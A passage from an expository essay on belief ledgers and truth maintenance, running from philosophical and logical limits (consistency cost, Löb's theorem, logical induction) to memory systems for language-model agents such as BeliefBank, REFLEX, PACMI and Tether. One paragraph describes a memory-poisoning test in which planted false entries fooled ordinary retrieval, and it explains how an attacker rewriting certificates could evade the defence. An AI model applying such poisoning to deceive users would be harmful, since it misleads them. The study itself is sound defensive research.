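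Gärdenfors had hoped to recover reasons from the ranking. Under the definition he discusses, one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second too. Doyle objects that this fails when a belief has two independent reasons. Suppose the clinic's website and its receptionist both give Monday as the opening day. The assistant can stop trusting either one and still believe the opening day is Monday, so by this definition neither is a reason. Storing a separate justification based on each source avoids the problem.

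Harman's premise about memory no longer holds for a machine. Cherniak (1988) roughly estimates in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* that a human mind contains 2.3 million concepts, facts, goals and memories of events. If each of these had ten justifications, and each justification listed five other beliefs, each by an eight-byte number, the record would take up 0.92 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

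Clutter is still a problem when the system uses the record, because an assistant that reads the record through a prompt has room for only some of the entries, and irrelevant ones can crowd out those it needs. Whether justifications rarely fail, as Gärdenfors assumes, depends on the subject. The assumption is reasonable for the boiling point of water but less so for opening hours copied from websites.

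The absurd consequence that worried Harman also follows if a system starts its ledger late. If the system already has a million beliefs with no recorded reasons, it would have to drop them all under the strict foundations approach. Doyle's default justification lets it keep them, but the ledger entries for those beliefs show only that nobody has objected yet.

Feldman suggests something better, a new justification that does not require remembering the old one. He no longer knows how he learned that Mario Cuomo is governor of New York, but he knows that his beliefs about prominent politicians are usually right and that nobody has corrected him on this one lately. If he believed that next Sunday would be sunny, with neither a forecast nor a good record with such beliefs, he thinks the belief would be unjustified. A system that keeps a ledger could do the same by checking a sample of its old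 beliefs on each topic and recording how many were right. This would give a belief current support even if its source stayed blank.

### Support that is spread over many beliefs

W. V. Quine raised a different difficulty in his 1951 essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". He argued that experience tests our beliefs as a group rather than one at a time, a view called holism. A claim yields a prediction only when combined with many other claims, so when the prediction fails, any of them could be wrong. A reasoner can therefore keep almost any belief by changing enough of the others.

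If Quine is right, the short lists of reasons in a ledger are misleading. The website's notice supports "the clinic opens on Monday" only if the site belongs to the right clinic, the page is up to date and the assistant read the entry for the right branch. If the ledger lists only the notice, the assistant will not withdraw the belief when it discovers that it read about the wrong branch. Someone could add the branch to the list, and then the assumption that nobody has hacked the site, but there is no obvious place to stop.

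Quine's essay partly inspired Doyle's 1979 program, whose "out" lists are a partial answer. With them, the assistant doesn't have to list in advance everything that could be wrong with the notice. But the problem solver must still recognise that reading about the wrong branch is one of those things.

The evidence that bears on a belief also differs from the steps that produced it. Everything the assistant knows about websites may bear on its belief about Monday, but a conventional program computed that belief in a definite series of steps from definite inputs, and it can record both. Holism therefore rules out a complete list of what supports the belief, but the program can still record where the belief came from. Cherniak (1983) counts Quine's picture of the belief system among philosophy's idealisations of memory. A real reasoner consults only a small part of what it has stored at any moment.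 The source of a language model's answer is harder to trace, because a single answer can depend on a great many weights at once.

### The cost of checking for contradictions

A ledger that compares its beliefs two at a time will miss some contradictions. Take these three:

- The clinic is open on 7 June.
- 7 June is a public holiday.
- The clinic closes on every public holiday.

Any two of them can be true together, but not all three. Cherniak's 2.3 million items form about 2.6 trillion pairs, which a program could check in a month at a million pairs a second. Checking every group of three at the same speed would take more than 60,000 years, and a contradiction may appear only when four or even forty beliefs are combined.

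A set of statements is consistent if they can all be true at once. The most direct way to find out is a truth table, with one line for every combination of true and false. A table for $n$ independent propositions has $2^n$ lines, just as $n$ assumptions gave $2^n$ environments in de Kleer's system. Cherniak worked out how far an ideal computer could get if it checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton:

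1. Light travels at about $3 \times 10^{10}$ centimetres per second and a proton is about $10^{-13}$ centimetres wide, so the computer checks about $3 \times 10^{23}$ lines per second.
2. Cherniak takes the universe to be 20 billion years old, which is about $6.3 \times 10^{17}$ seconds.
3. Since the big bang, the computer would have checked just under $2 \times 10^{41}$ lines.
4. The table for 138 propositions has $2^{138} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{41}$ lines, so it would be little more than half done.

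Each extra proposition doubles the table, so the details of the calculation hardly affect the limit. Using today's estimate of 13.8 billion years for the age of the universe lowers the limit by one proposition. A computer a thousand times faster would raise it by about ten.

A truth table is also about the slowest method. Programs called SAT solvers work out the consequences of each partial choice and skip large parts of the table, and they can handle many practical problems with millions of propositions. However, a particular method can still be too slow on a small problem. Suppose the assistant believes that 31 patients each have a slot to themselves on a day with 30 slots. Counting reveals the contradiction. Other proof methods have short proofs for puzzles of this form, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes a 1985 proof by Haken that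 resolution, the method behind many automated theorem provers, needs exponentially long ones.

Whether some method is fast in every case depends on what kind of statements the ledger contains.

| Statements in the ledger | Example | How hard it is to check consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and simple rules, in which a set of conditions leads to one conclusion | If the website is right, the clinic opens on Monday | Fast methods exist |
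| Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" | Either the website or the directory is right | No known method is fast in every case |
| Unrestricted use of "every" and "some" | Every doctor refers some patient to another doctor | No method works in every case |

"Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The middle row is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November 2026. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt by a fleet of AI agents to answer it. The answer would not change the bottom row, where a program searching for a contradiction will eventually find one if it exists but may search forever if there is none.

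A justification without an "out" list is one of the simple rules in the top row. A ledger can therefore quickly check whether its recorded beliefs and rules lead to a contradiction that the problem solver has marked, but it can't check whether any have been missed. Doyle's program leaves even a known contradiction in place when the contradiction doesn't depend on any assumption the program can withdraw.

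Harman accepts this for people too. He thinks they should avoid contradictions they recognise, but they may lack the time or ability to find the cause. It can then be better to keep the conflicting beliefs and draw no conclusions from the conflict. Under Cherniak's theory of minimal rationality, a rational agent has to make only some of the valid inferences from its beliefs. An appointment assistant could sensibly check the few dozen beliefs relevant to a booking before making it.

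### When contradictory beliefs are reasonable

Some contradictions may be worth keeping, even for a reasoner with unlimited time. In 1965 the logician David Makinson described the preface paradox. An author has checked every statement in a long book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes, since all books of that length do. The statements and the admission cannot all be true, yet the author seems to have good reason to believe each one.

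The numbers make this vivid. Suppose a ledger has 1,000 entries, each 99% likely to be right, and their errors are independent. The chance that all of them are right is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. The system should therefore be almost certain that its ledger contains an error. If it treats this as one more belief, the ledger becomes inconsistent, and the only ways to restore consistency are to delete an entry that is very probably right or to deny the obvious. The theories of the previous section handle this differently. In AGM, an inconsistent belief set contains every sentence, including "the clinic is on the moon". De Kleer's system can record that the 1,001 beliefs are not jointly possible and still use any consistent selection of them.

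One reply is to replace all-or-nothing belief with probabilities. The author can consistently be 99% sure of each statement and almost sure that they are not all true. This means giving up the step from believing each of two claims to believing both. That step is harmless for a few claims, but a plan that needs all 1,000 entries to be right will almost certainly fail.

Degrees of belief have their own standard of consistency, which philosophers call coherence. (This is different from the coherence approach to belief revision.) A reasoner's degrees of belief $P$ are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For any statements $A$ and $B$:

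- $P(A) \geq 0$.
- $P(A) = 1$ if $A$ is a logical truth.
- $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B)$ if $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended these laws with an argument about bets. Suppose an assistant is 60% confident that the clinic opens on Monday and 60% confident that it does not. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the clinic opens on Monday, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and gets back a dollar, because exactly one ticket pays out, so it loses 20 cents whether or not the clinic opens. Reasoners whose degrees of belief break the laws are open to a combination of bets like this, which philosophers call a Dutch book.

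Checking probabilities in pairs can miss a conflict, just as it can with flat contradictions. Suppose the assistant is 70% confident of each of the three claims about 7 June. Any two of these figures are compatible. But at most two of the claims can be true, so the three probabilities can add up to at most 200%, and here they add up to 210%. At 60% each, they would add up to 180% and there would be no conflict.

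Checking coherence is at least as hard as checking consistency. If each statement in a set has probability 1, these probabilities are coherent exactly when the statements can all be true together. A method that always checked coherence quickly could therefore also check consistency quickly.

Harman also objected that degrees of belief lead to what he called a combinatorial explosion. To update correctly on any evidence, a reasoner needs a probability for every combination of its propositions, which for 138 propositions means $3.5 \times 10^{41}$ numbers. A program can use far fewer if it assumes that most propositions are independent of each other, but it will then be overconfident when two of them share a hidden source, as in the copied directory listing.

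To be coherent, a reasoner must also know all of logic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so it follows from $1 + 1 = 2$, and the laws of probability require at least as much confidence in it as in $1 + 1 = 2$. Someone who has not worked out the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%, which is incoherent. A practical ledger can use probabilities and check them within small groups of related beliefs, but it cannot be made fully coherent.

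### Can a system prove that it is right?

Suppose a ledger contains an entry about itself, such as "everything this system proves is true". That entry would support all the others, but two theorems of mathematical logic show that a system cannot prove it.

The first is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. In plain words, a consistent system that can do arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. More exactly, let $T$ be a consistent theory that includes standard arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Write $\Box \varphi$ for the sentence of arithmetic expressing that $T$ proves $\varphi$, $\bot$ for a contradiction such as $0 = 1$, and $T \vdash \varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Then

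$$T \nvdash \neg \Box \bot$$

The second is a more general result that Martin Löb proved in 1955. In plain words, a system can prove "if I can prove this, it is true" only about statements that it can already prove. For the same kind of theory:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box \varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

The proof uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. Arithmetic is rich enough to contain a sentence $\psi$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box \psi \rightarrow \varphi$, or "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". The proof assumes that $T$ proves $\Box \varphi \rightarrow \varphi$.

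1. $T$ can reason as follows. If there is a proof of $\psi$, there is also a proof of the equivalent sentence $\Box \psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
2. If there is a proof of $\psi$, there is also a proof of $\Box \psi$, because $T$ can check the first proof. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of $\varphi$. So $T$ proves $\Box \psi \rightarrow \Box \varphi$.
3. By assumption, $T$ proves $\Box \varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. So $T$ proves $\Box \psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
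4. That sentence is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$. It can check this proof too, so it proves $\Box \psi$.
5. From steps 3 and 4, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which $\varphi$ is a contradiction, $\bot$. The sentence $\Box \bot \rightarrow \bot$ is equivalent to $\neg \Box \bot$, which expresses the consistency of $T$, so if $T$ proved its own consistency, it would also prove the contradiction.

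Despite these theorems, a ledger can store its proofs and a simple program can check each step. A stronger theory can prove that $T$ is consistent, but the same limit applies to the stronger theory. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that one. The theorems also don't affect trust based on experience. If 9,990 of the last 10,000 conclusions were correct when someone checked them, that is good evidence that the next one is correct.

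### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Proof is a demanding standard, and one might hope that knowledge or belief would be easier. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that a similar problem arises for knowledge. Let $K$ be a predicate that applies to sentences, with $K\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$ meaning that the system knows the sentence $\varphi$. Two requirements look harmless:

- Whatever the system knows is true: $T \vdash K\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner \rightarrow \varphi$ for every sentence $\varphi$.
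- The system knows whatever the theory proves: if $T \vdash \varphi$, then $T \vdash K\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$.

In a common form of Montague's theorem, no consistent theory with basic arithmetic can require both that whatever the system knows is true and that the system knows whatever the theory proves. The proof uses a sentence $\lambda$ equivalent to "the system does not know $\lambda$". If the system knew $\lambda$, then $\lambda$ would be true and the system would not know it. So the system does not know $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ is therefore true. But the theory has now proved $\lambda$, so by the second requirement the system knows it, which is a contradiction.

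Beliefs can be false, so the first requirement is too strong for them. Richmond Thomason found in 1980 that weaker ones also lead to disaster. Suppose a reasoner believes the logical consequences of its beliefs, believes basic arithmetic, and believes that it believes whatever it does believe. Suppose it also has complete trust in itself, so that for every sentence it believes "if I believe this, it is true". In symbols, with $B$ for belief, the last two conditions are

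$$B\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner \rightarrow B\ulcorner B\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner\urcorner \qquad \text{and} \qquad B\ulcorner B\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner \rightarrow \varphi\urcorner$$

Such a reasoner believes every sentence whatever. The argument resembles Löb's, but it takes place within the reasoner's beliefs.

A practical ledger need not meet these conditions. It does not contain all the logical consequences of its entries, and its designers can leave out the general rule that its beliefs are true. They can also keep entries about the clinic separate from entries about the ledger, so that no entry refers to itself. An entry such as "belief 17 is in, and rests on the website" is then harmless. When a belief is allowed to depend on its own absence, Doyle's program finds no stable label for it.

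### Knowing that one knows

Epistemic logicians, who study the logic of knowledge, often assume that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Timothy Williamson attacked this in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) with an argument that needs no self-referential sentences. Someone feels cold at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels warm by noon. Throughout the morning she pays attention to whether she feels cold, but she cannot notice the change from one millisecond to the next. Let $C_i$ mean that she feels cold at millisecond $i$, and $K C_i$ that she knows it at that moment. Consider two assumptions:

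$$C_i \rightarrow K C_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad K C_i \rightarrow C_{i+1}$$

The first assumption is that whenever she feels cold, she knows it. The second is a margin for error, which means that she knows she feels cold only if she still feels cold a millisecond later. She would be almost equally confident then, so if she were wrong, her confidence now would not be reliable enough to count as knowledge. She feels cold at dawn, so by the first assumption she knows it, and by the second she feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating this step about 21.6 million times, once for each millisecond in six hours, leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. But she doesn't, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

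Williamson rejects the first assumption. Since knowledge can also fade gradually, he concludes that someone can know something without being in a position to know that they know it. Critics such as Selim Berker question the second assumption. If feeling cold partly consists in believing that you feel cold, the feeling and the belief may end at the same moment, so no margin is needed.

Whether Williamson's argument applies to a ledger depends on what the system has to detect. A truth maintenance system stores "in" or "out" for each belief and can read the label exactly, so there is no gradual change to miss. But it can't tell from the label alone whether the belief amounts to knowledge, because that depends partly on the clinic and on how reliable the website is. The argument may also apply to a language model, which can treat a claim as true when answering most questions but not others. Its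 reports of its beliefs would then be unreliable near the borderline but could still be accurate in clear cases.

### A reasoner that knows its own probabilities

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that approximate self-knowledge is possible. They describe a program called a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Its probabilities work like market prices. A share in a statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A separate, slow process keeps proving theorems. The program is a logical inductor if no trader with a fast strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits from its prices. This condition is weaker than a ban on all Dutch books, because it protects only against bettors who can compute their bets quickly.

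The statements can be about the prices themselves. Let $P_n(\varphi_n)$ be the price on day $n$ of the $n$th statement in some list that a fast program can generate. Choose bounds $a_n$ and $b_n$ that the program can compute quickly from the prices, and a margin $\delta_n$ that shrinks towards zero. The self-knowledge theorem then guarantees an error $\varepsilon_n$, which also shrinks towards zero, such that

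$$\text{if } a_n + \delta_n < P_n(\varphi_n) < b_n - \delta_n, \text{ then } P_n(\text{“}a_n < P_n(\varphi_n) < b_n\text{”}) > 1 - \varepsilon_n$$

If the price is outside the bounds by more than the margin, the inductor gives the quoted statement a probability below $\varepsilon_n$. For example, if late in the process it gives a 10% chance that a particular digit of $\pi$ is a 7, it will be almost certain that its probability for this claim is between 9% and 11%.

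The margin also helps with paradoxes. One example is a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying it, while if the price were clearly above, the statement would be false and they would sell. The price therefore approaches 50 cents as the days pass, and no trader can exploit the tiny difference from 50 cents that decides whether the statement is true.

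A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which is sensible because it will have had longer to think. *Logical Induction* avoids a conflict with Löb's theorem by giving up certainty. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the inductor has only limited-precision access to its future beliefs.

This shows that self-reference alone does not prevent a system from knowing what it believes. But no one could run a useful ledger this way. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees may take extremely long to apply. The theorem also covers only the first of the four questions a ledger should answer. A logical inductor can learn that its price for a statement is 10 cents, but that price combines many traders' trades, and the theorem does not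 show that the inductor can learn which traders set it or why.

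## Can a ledger be attached to a language model from outside?

Researchers have attached ledgers to language models since at least 2021, and the ledgers themselves work well. An ordinary program stores the entries and works out what to withdraw when one fails, as Doyle's and de Kleer's programs did. The language model replaces their problem solver, supplying the claims and the reasons for them. In most designs, it also reads the relevant entries before it answers. Most failures come from the model, which can record the wrong reasons or answer without using what it reads.

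### Choosing which answers to keep

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) built an early design around Macaw, a small question-answering model that they did not retrain. They asked it yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true claims, but nearly half of the claims it accepted were false, including the claim that a poodle is a bathroom.

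The BeliefBank stores each claim with a label, true or false, and a weight that reflects Macaw's confidence. The researchers supplied 2,612 constraints, such as that every dog has a tail and that nothing is both a dog and a bird. These have weights too. After each batch of questions, a program called a constraint solver looks for the set of labels with the lowest total cost:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{\text{reversed answers}} w_i + \sum_{\text{broken constraints}} c_j$$

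Here $w_i$ is the weight of an answer and $c_j$ the weight of a constraint. The first sum keeps the solver from changing the model's answers unnecessarily. Computer scientists call this optimization problem weighted MaxSAT.

Macaw answered, for example, that a pine is a tree, a plant and a vertebrate. Suppose these answers have weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and the constraints "every tree is a plant" and "no plant is a vertebrate" each have a weight of 1.

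| What the solver does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Keeps all three answers | 1.0 |
| Rejects "vertebrate" | 0.6 |
| Rejects "plant" | 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 |
| Rejects "plant" and "tree" | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |

The solver rejects "vertebrate", which is also the right choice.

A second mechanism copies three relevant entries into the prompt before each new question. When the prompt included Macaw's earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish, Macaw stopped answering that swallows have gills.

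Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of applicable constraints that the beliefs satisfied. It rose from 72.5% to 96.0% with the solver and to 97.0% with both mechanisms. The F1 score, which falls when a system accepts false claims or misses true ones, rose from 69.3 to 86.6. But the solver sometimes reversed a true belief to make the beliefs more consistent. For example, it reversed Macaw's correct belief that a rat is not a cat, because several weak constraints, based on beliefs such as that rats have tails and catch mice, outweighed a strong one.

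BeliefBank tracks conflicts between beliefs but not their sources. People selected the links between beliefs from databases of general knowledge.

### Asking the model for its reasons

In a successor called REFLEX, the model supplies the links as well. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, tested it on multiple-choice questions such as whether giraffes or spiders give live birth. Their model accepted both options when asked about each separately, and it was more confident about the spiders. REFLEX proceeds as follows:

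1. It turns each option into a claim, such as "giraffes give live birth".
2. It asks the model for premises that would establish the claim. For the giraffe, the model offers "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal".
3. It asks the model whether each premise is true and whether the premises together imply the claim, and records the model's confidence in each answer.
4. It repeats this for the premises, down to a fixed depth. It also adds the negation of every claim, with a constraint that exactly one of the two should be true.
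5. A solver finds the labels with the lowest cost, discards any rule that conflicts with them and reads off the answer.

The resulting graph averages more than 350 claims per question. On three sets of test questions, the repair made the beliefs much more consistent but hardly changed how many answers were right.

| Test set | Consistency before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
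| EntailmentBank | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

BeliefBank had improved accuracy as well. The two experiments used different models and questions, so they can't be compared closely, but where the constraints came from probably matters. People had checked BeliefBank's constraints, so the solver could use knowledge that Macaw had failed to apply. In REFLEX, the claims, premises and links all came from one model, so agreement among them is weak evidence of truth, just as a directory copied from a website does not confirm the website's information.

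Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the model had left out a rule it needed, and in about another 30%, it held a false belief that the solver failed to correct. About 10% involved a bad rule. In one case, the model reasoned that some people don't mind keeping still for an hour, that breathing is a kind of movement, and that some people therefore don't mind not breathing for an hour.

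### Memories that go out of date

REFLEX builds a new graph for every question. More recent work deals with agents, which use tools and keep a memory across many sessions. Memory saves an agent from repeating work, but an entry that was accurate when the agent wrote it can be false a month later.

PACMI, by Wang and colleagues, passes the effects of new evidence along a graph of memories. Suppose an agent remembers that a hotel has rooms on 10 January, has recommended the hotel for that reason and has planned a trip around the recommendation. It then learns that the hotel is full. A language model compares this news with each memory and classifies the relation, for instance as an update, a contradiction or unrelated. The program marks the memory about the rooms as "superseded", then follows the links and marks the recommendation as "needs verification" and the plan as "historical only". All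 other memories remain "active".

PACMI never deletes the text, so the agent can still report what it believed last week. A rival system that let a model rewrite memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly.

On 300 test questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best rival made 29. Little of this advantage came from passing changes along the graph. With that step switched off, PACMI made 11 errors, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). A separate check for questions that take an outdated fact for granted mattered far more. Without it, PACMI got 50 of 100 such questions wrong instead of 3. Each test case had only six old memories and one new piece of evidence. The model saw up to five entries at a time, nearly always including the new one, and could usually work out the consequences by itself.

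In a large memory, new information and the entry it affects may never appear in the same prompt. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this problem in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*. In one simulated history, a user pastes a document stating that the software library grouse v2 depends on aspen v3, which depends on the signing key onyx v4. The agent checks all three and they pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked, and six sessions after that, asks the agent to publish grouse. A search of the memory for "grouse" finds the old pass and nothing about the key.

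The Tether system prompts the model that writes the memory to list, with each verdict, the exact versions that the verdict rests on. Before the agent reads a verdict, a program follows these links through the whole memory. If anything along the way has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the verdict as "not established". The agent never sees the links.

The main test covered 2,903 decisions about whether to publish an item. The table gives the share of faulty items that the agent published, counting only items whose fault lay in something they depended on. It also gives the number of verification calls per item.

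| Memory | Faulty items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent checks everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0, an existing memory system | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem, another | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti, another | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, with all earlier passes withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether used 37% fewer checks than an agent that checks everything. The links save work by showing which verdicts a failure doesn't affect. Withdrawing every earlier pass was just as safe, but the agent then had to recheck items that were fine.

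The agent did poorly when it had to follow the chain of reasons itself. With the unlinked memory, 657 of the items it decided on without checking had an outdated pass and no record of the failure in the prompt. It published 645 of them. When the prompt did include a record of the failure, it still published 199 of 318 items.

### Changes that nobody announces

PACMI and Tether can react only to news that reaches the memory. A clinic may change its opening day on its website without telling anyone. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, therefore store each entry with a derivation certificate, a short list of look-ups and the results they gave when the agent wrote the entry. An entry about the clinic would come with an instruction to fetch the page and the value "Monday". Before using the entry, a program repeats the look-ups. If $f_1, \dots, f_r$ are the look-ups, $v_1,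 \dots, v_r$ the stored results and $W$ the present state of the world, the agent may use the entry only if

$$f_1(W) = v_1,\quad f_2(W) = v_2,\quad \dots,\quad f_r(W) = v_r$$

Ren and Zhang tested this on 700 tasks in simulated apps for payments, messages, music and notes. The agent did each task six times. In half the trials, they secretly changed the relevant data after the third attempt. In one change, a phone number passes to a different person, so an agent that remembers which payment account belongs to the number sends money to a stranger.

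| Memory | Success in runs 4–6, no change | Success in runs 4–6, after a hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 83.4% | 18.4% |
| Certificates | 80.7% | 70.6% |

After a hidden change, ordinary retrieval did far worse than no memory. It also led to 143 actions on the wrong target, such as payments to the wrong person, compared with one when certificates were used. None of the 4,615 approvals of stored entries based on certificates was for an outdated entry.

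For these tasks, people had written a certificate procedure for each type of task. In a further test on 87 unfamiliar tasks, the model wrote its own certificates. It produced usable ones for 54 tasks, and when the data changed, they caught 34 of 37 outdated entries. The certificates for the other three left out something that the entry depended on.

Certificates written by people can also leave things out, because checking everything takes a lot of work. To confirm that a song is still the most played in a collection, the standard certificate checks which songs are in the collection and looks up the play counts of the old top three. In 18 similar tasks, the researchers moved an item from lower down to the top, and the short certificates missed the change every time. A full scan caught all 18 changes but needed about three times as many look-ups. Quine's point about support applies too, because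 a short list of reasons always leaves out something that could matter.

### Missing, wrong and planted entries

If the links are right, computing the consequences is largely a solved problem. The AutoResearch ledger that Kumar and colleagues built for research claims gave the same results as their Doyle-style and de Kleer-style programs on 3,551 of the 3,600 test revisions. Most of the differences involved statements that were already blocked or pairs of items linked twice.

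Kumar and colleagues then deliberately damaged the links. With 5% of the true links missing, the ledger failed to withdraw 17.2% of the statements it should have withdrawn. This exceeds the share of missing links because one gap can cut off everything further along. If each link has a 5% chance of being absent, a chain of three is complete with probability $0.95^3 \approx 0.857$, so about one chain in seven is broken. Adding 10% false links left 23.4% of invalid statements in place, and recording every "both are needed" as "either is enough" left 57.1% in place. The ledger gives no warning of these failures, and it reported no errors when a true dependency was never recorded.

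How often a model leaves out a link depends on when users mention the dependency. When they stated it in the same session as the check, Tether's writer recorded 2,574 of 2,578 links. When they mentioned it two sessions after the check, the writer recorded only 66%, and the agent published 22.1% of the items with a fault further up the chain. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, serving as both writer and agent, published 30% of such items even when users stated dependencies alongside the checks. About half of those errors came from missing links and half from failures that the model never wrote down.

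Ordinary language also caused trouble when Wang and colleagues replayed 24 real security advisories. When the user mentioned an advisory only briefly, it gave a range of affected versions without naming each one. Tether's writer left most of those versions marked as passing, and the agent published about two thirds of them.

All the dependencies in these tests were stated explicitly in the documents that users pasted. Kumar and colleagues also put 13 real corrections to scientific software through their ledger, but the developers wrote the links themselves. Neither experiment shows how well a model recognises an unstated dependency.

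The model must also judge which sources apply. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, describes MATRIX, a ledger for office procedures in which a model picks out the company policies that bear on a decision. Salas notes that if the model picks the wrong policy, the ledger will preserve the mistake. In one comparison, workflows with and without MATRIX always chose the expected action, but they differed in whether they cited documents that had no authority over it. Checking only the final answers would have missed this difference. When a fixed rule replaced the model's judgement in spotting incomplete files, it caught every incomplete file in a new set but also rejected every complete one.

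Someone may also plant a false entry. Ren and Zhang planted false entries for eight tasks before the agent's first run. On the three question-answering tasks, an agent with ordinary retrieval gave the planted answer in all 36 runs. Their system first checks whether a stored answer follows from the values in its certificate, and it rejected every planted entry. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers left the certificates intact and each false entry contradicted its own evidence. An attacker who could also rewrite the certificate would pass this check, and only the live look-ups might still reveal the false entry.

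Each existing benchmark covers only some of these problems. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do and why, including 26 benchmarks and datasets. None of the benchmarks tests the complete chain of provenance, and few systems are described as protecting their records against later tampering. The survey collected works by following citations from 15 starting works, so it may have missed some.

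### Did the answer use its entry?

The survey distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that influence it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it. A ledger entry can also support an answer without influencing it, as with the clinic's website, if the model would have given the same answer from its weights. This second mismatch is harder to notice.

Two of the designs avoid this by taking the final step away from the model, so that the recorded entry itself produces the output. In REFLEX the solver chooses the answer. In Ren and Zhang's system, when a certificate confirms the stored answer to a question, the program submits that answer without running the model.

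The same difficulty then applies to the premises. The model's "yes" to "mammals give live birth" still comes from its weights, with no record of why. Kassner and colleagues call REFLEX's explanations faithful to the system as a whole and make no claim about how the language model inside it reasons. REFLEX also prompts the model for premises in favour of every option, including those the model rejects. The premises are therefore reasons that would support a claim, much like the plausible reasons that Nisbett and Wilson's observers gave for other people's judgements.

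A model that reads the ledger and then answers freely may not use what it read. All three of PACMI's errors came after the program had correctly detected the outdated assumption. In the Tether experiments, the Qwen agent rechecked 98% of items with A-Mem or Graphiti as its memory, so the stored verdicts saved it almost no work.

The best evidence that an agent uses its entries is the row of the Tether table where the program withdrew every earlier pass. The stored records were the same as in the memory of separate facts. Only the status shown to the agent changed, from "passed" to "not established", and the share of faulty items published fell from 61.9% to 0.3%. But the items had invented names such as grouse v2, so the model had no beliefs about them from training that could conflict with the entry.

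A proper test needs such a competitor. In the clinic example, a tester would ask the same question with no entry, with the entry giving Monday, and with it giving Tuesday, keeping the rest of the prompt identical.

| No entry | Entry gives Monday | Entry gives Tuesday | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Monday | Tuesday | The entry produced the answer |
| Monday | Monday | Monday | The entry had no effect |
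| Monday | Monday | Tuesday | The entry can change the answer, but "Monday" did not need it |

The last pattern is the easiest to misread. Changing the entry changes the answer, so the ledger appears to control it, but deleting the entry leaves the answer at "Monday".

A model's answers vary from run to run, so the test should compare probabilities over many runs. Two differences are needed:

$$\text{control} = P(\text{Tuesday} \mid \text{entry gives Tuesday}) - P(\text{Tuesday} \mid \text{entry gives Monday})$$

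$$\text{need} = P(\text{Monday} \mid \text{entry gives Monday}) - P(\text{Monday} \mid \text{no entry})$$

In the last pattern, control is close to 1 and need is close to 0. Both must be high for an answer to depend on its entry in the way a ledger requires.

The test should include questions that depend on the belief without mentioning it, such as which day's bus timetable to consult, because a model might repeat an entry when asked about it but ignore it when planning. It should also include a change to an unrelated entry, such as one about parking, to check that the answer doesn't change whenever any part of the prompt changes.

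BeliefBank produced one case of this kind by accident, in which a false entry overrode what the model had learned in training. Macaw had correctly answered that a poodle is a dog, but it changed its answer when the prompt included its earlier mistake that a poodle is not a mammal.

The test takes many calls to the model for each entry, so an operator could run it only on a sample or on the beliefs that matter most. If an answer stays the same after its entry is removed, the test also doesn't show where the answer came from. It could come from another line of the prompt or from the weights, whose contents the ledger doesn't record.

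## Does a language model have beliefs that could be listed?

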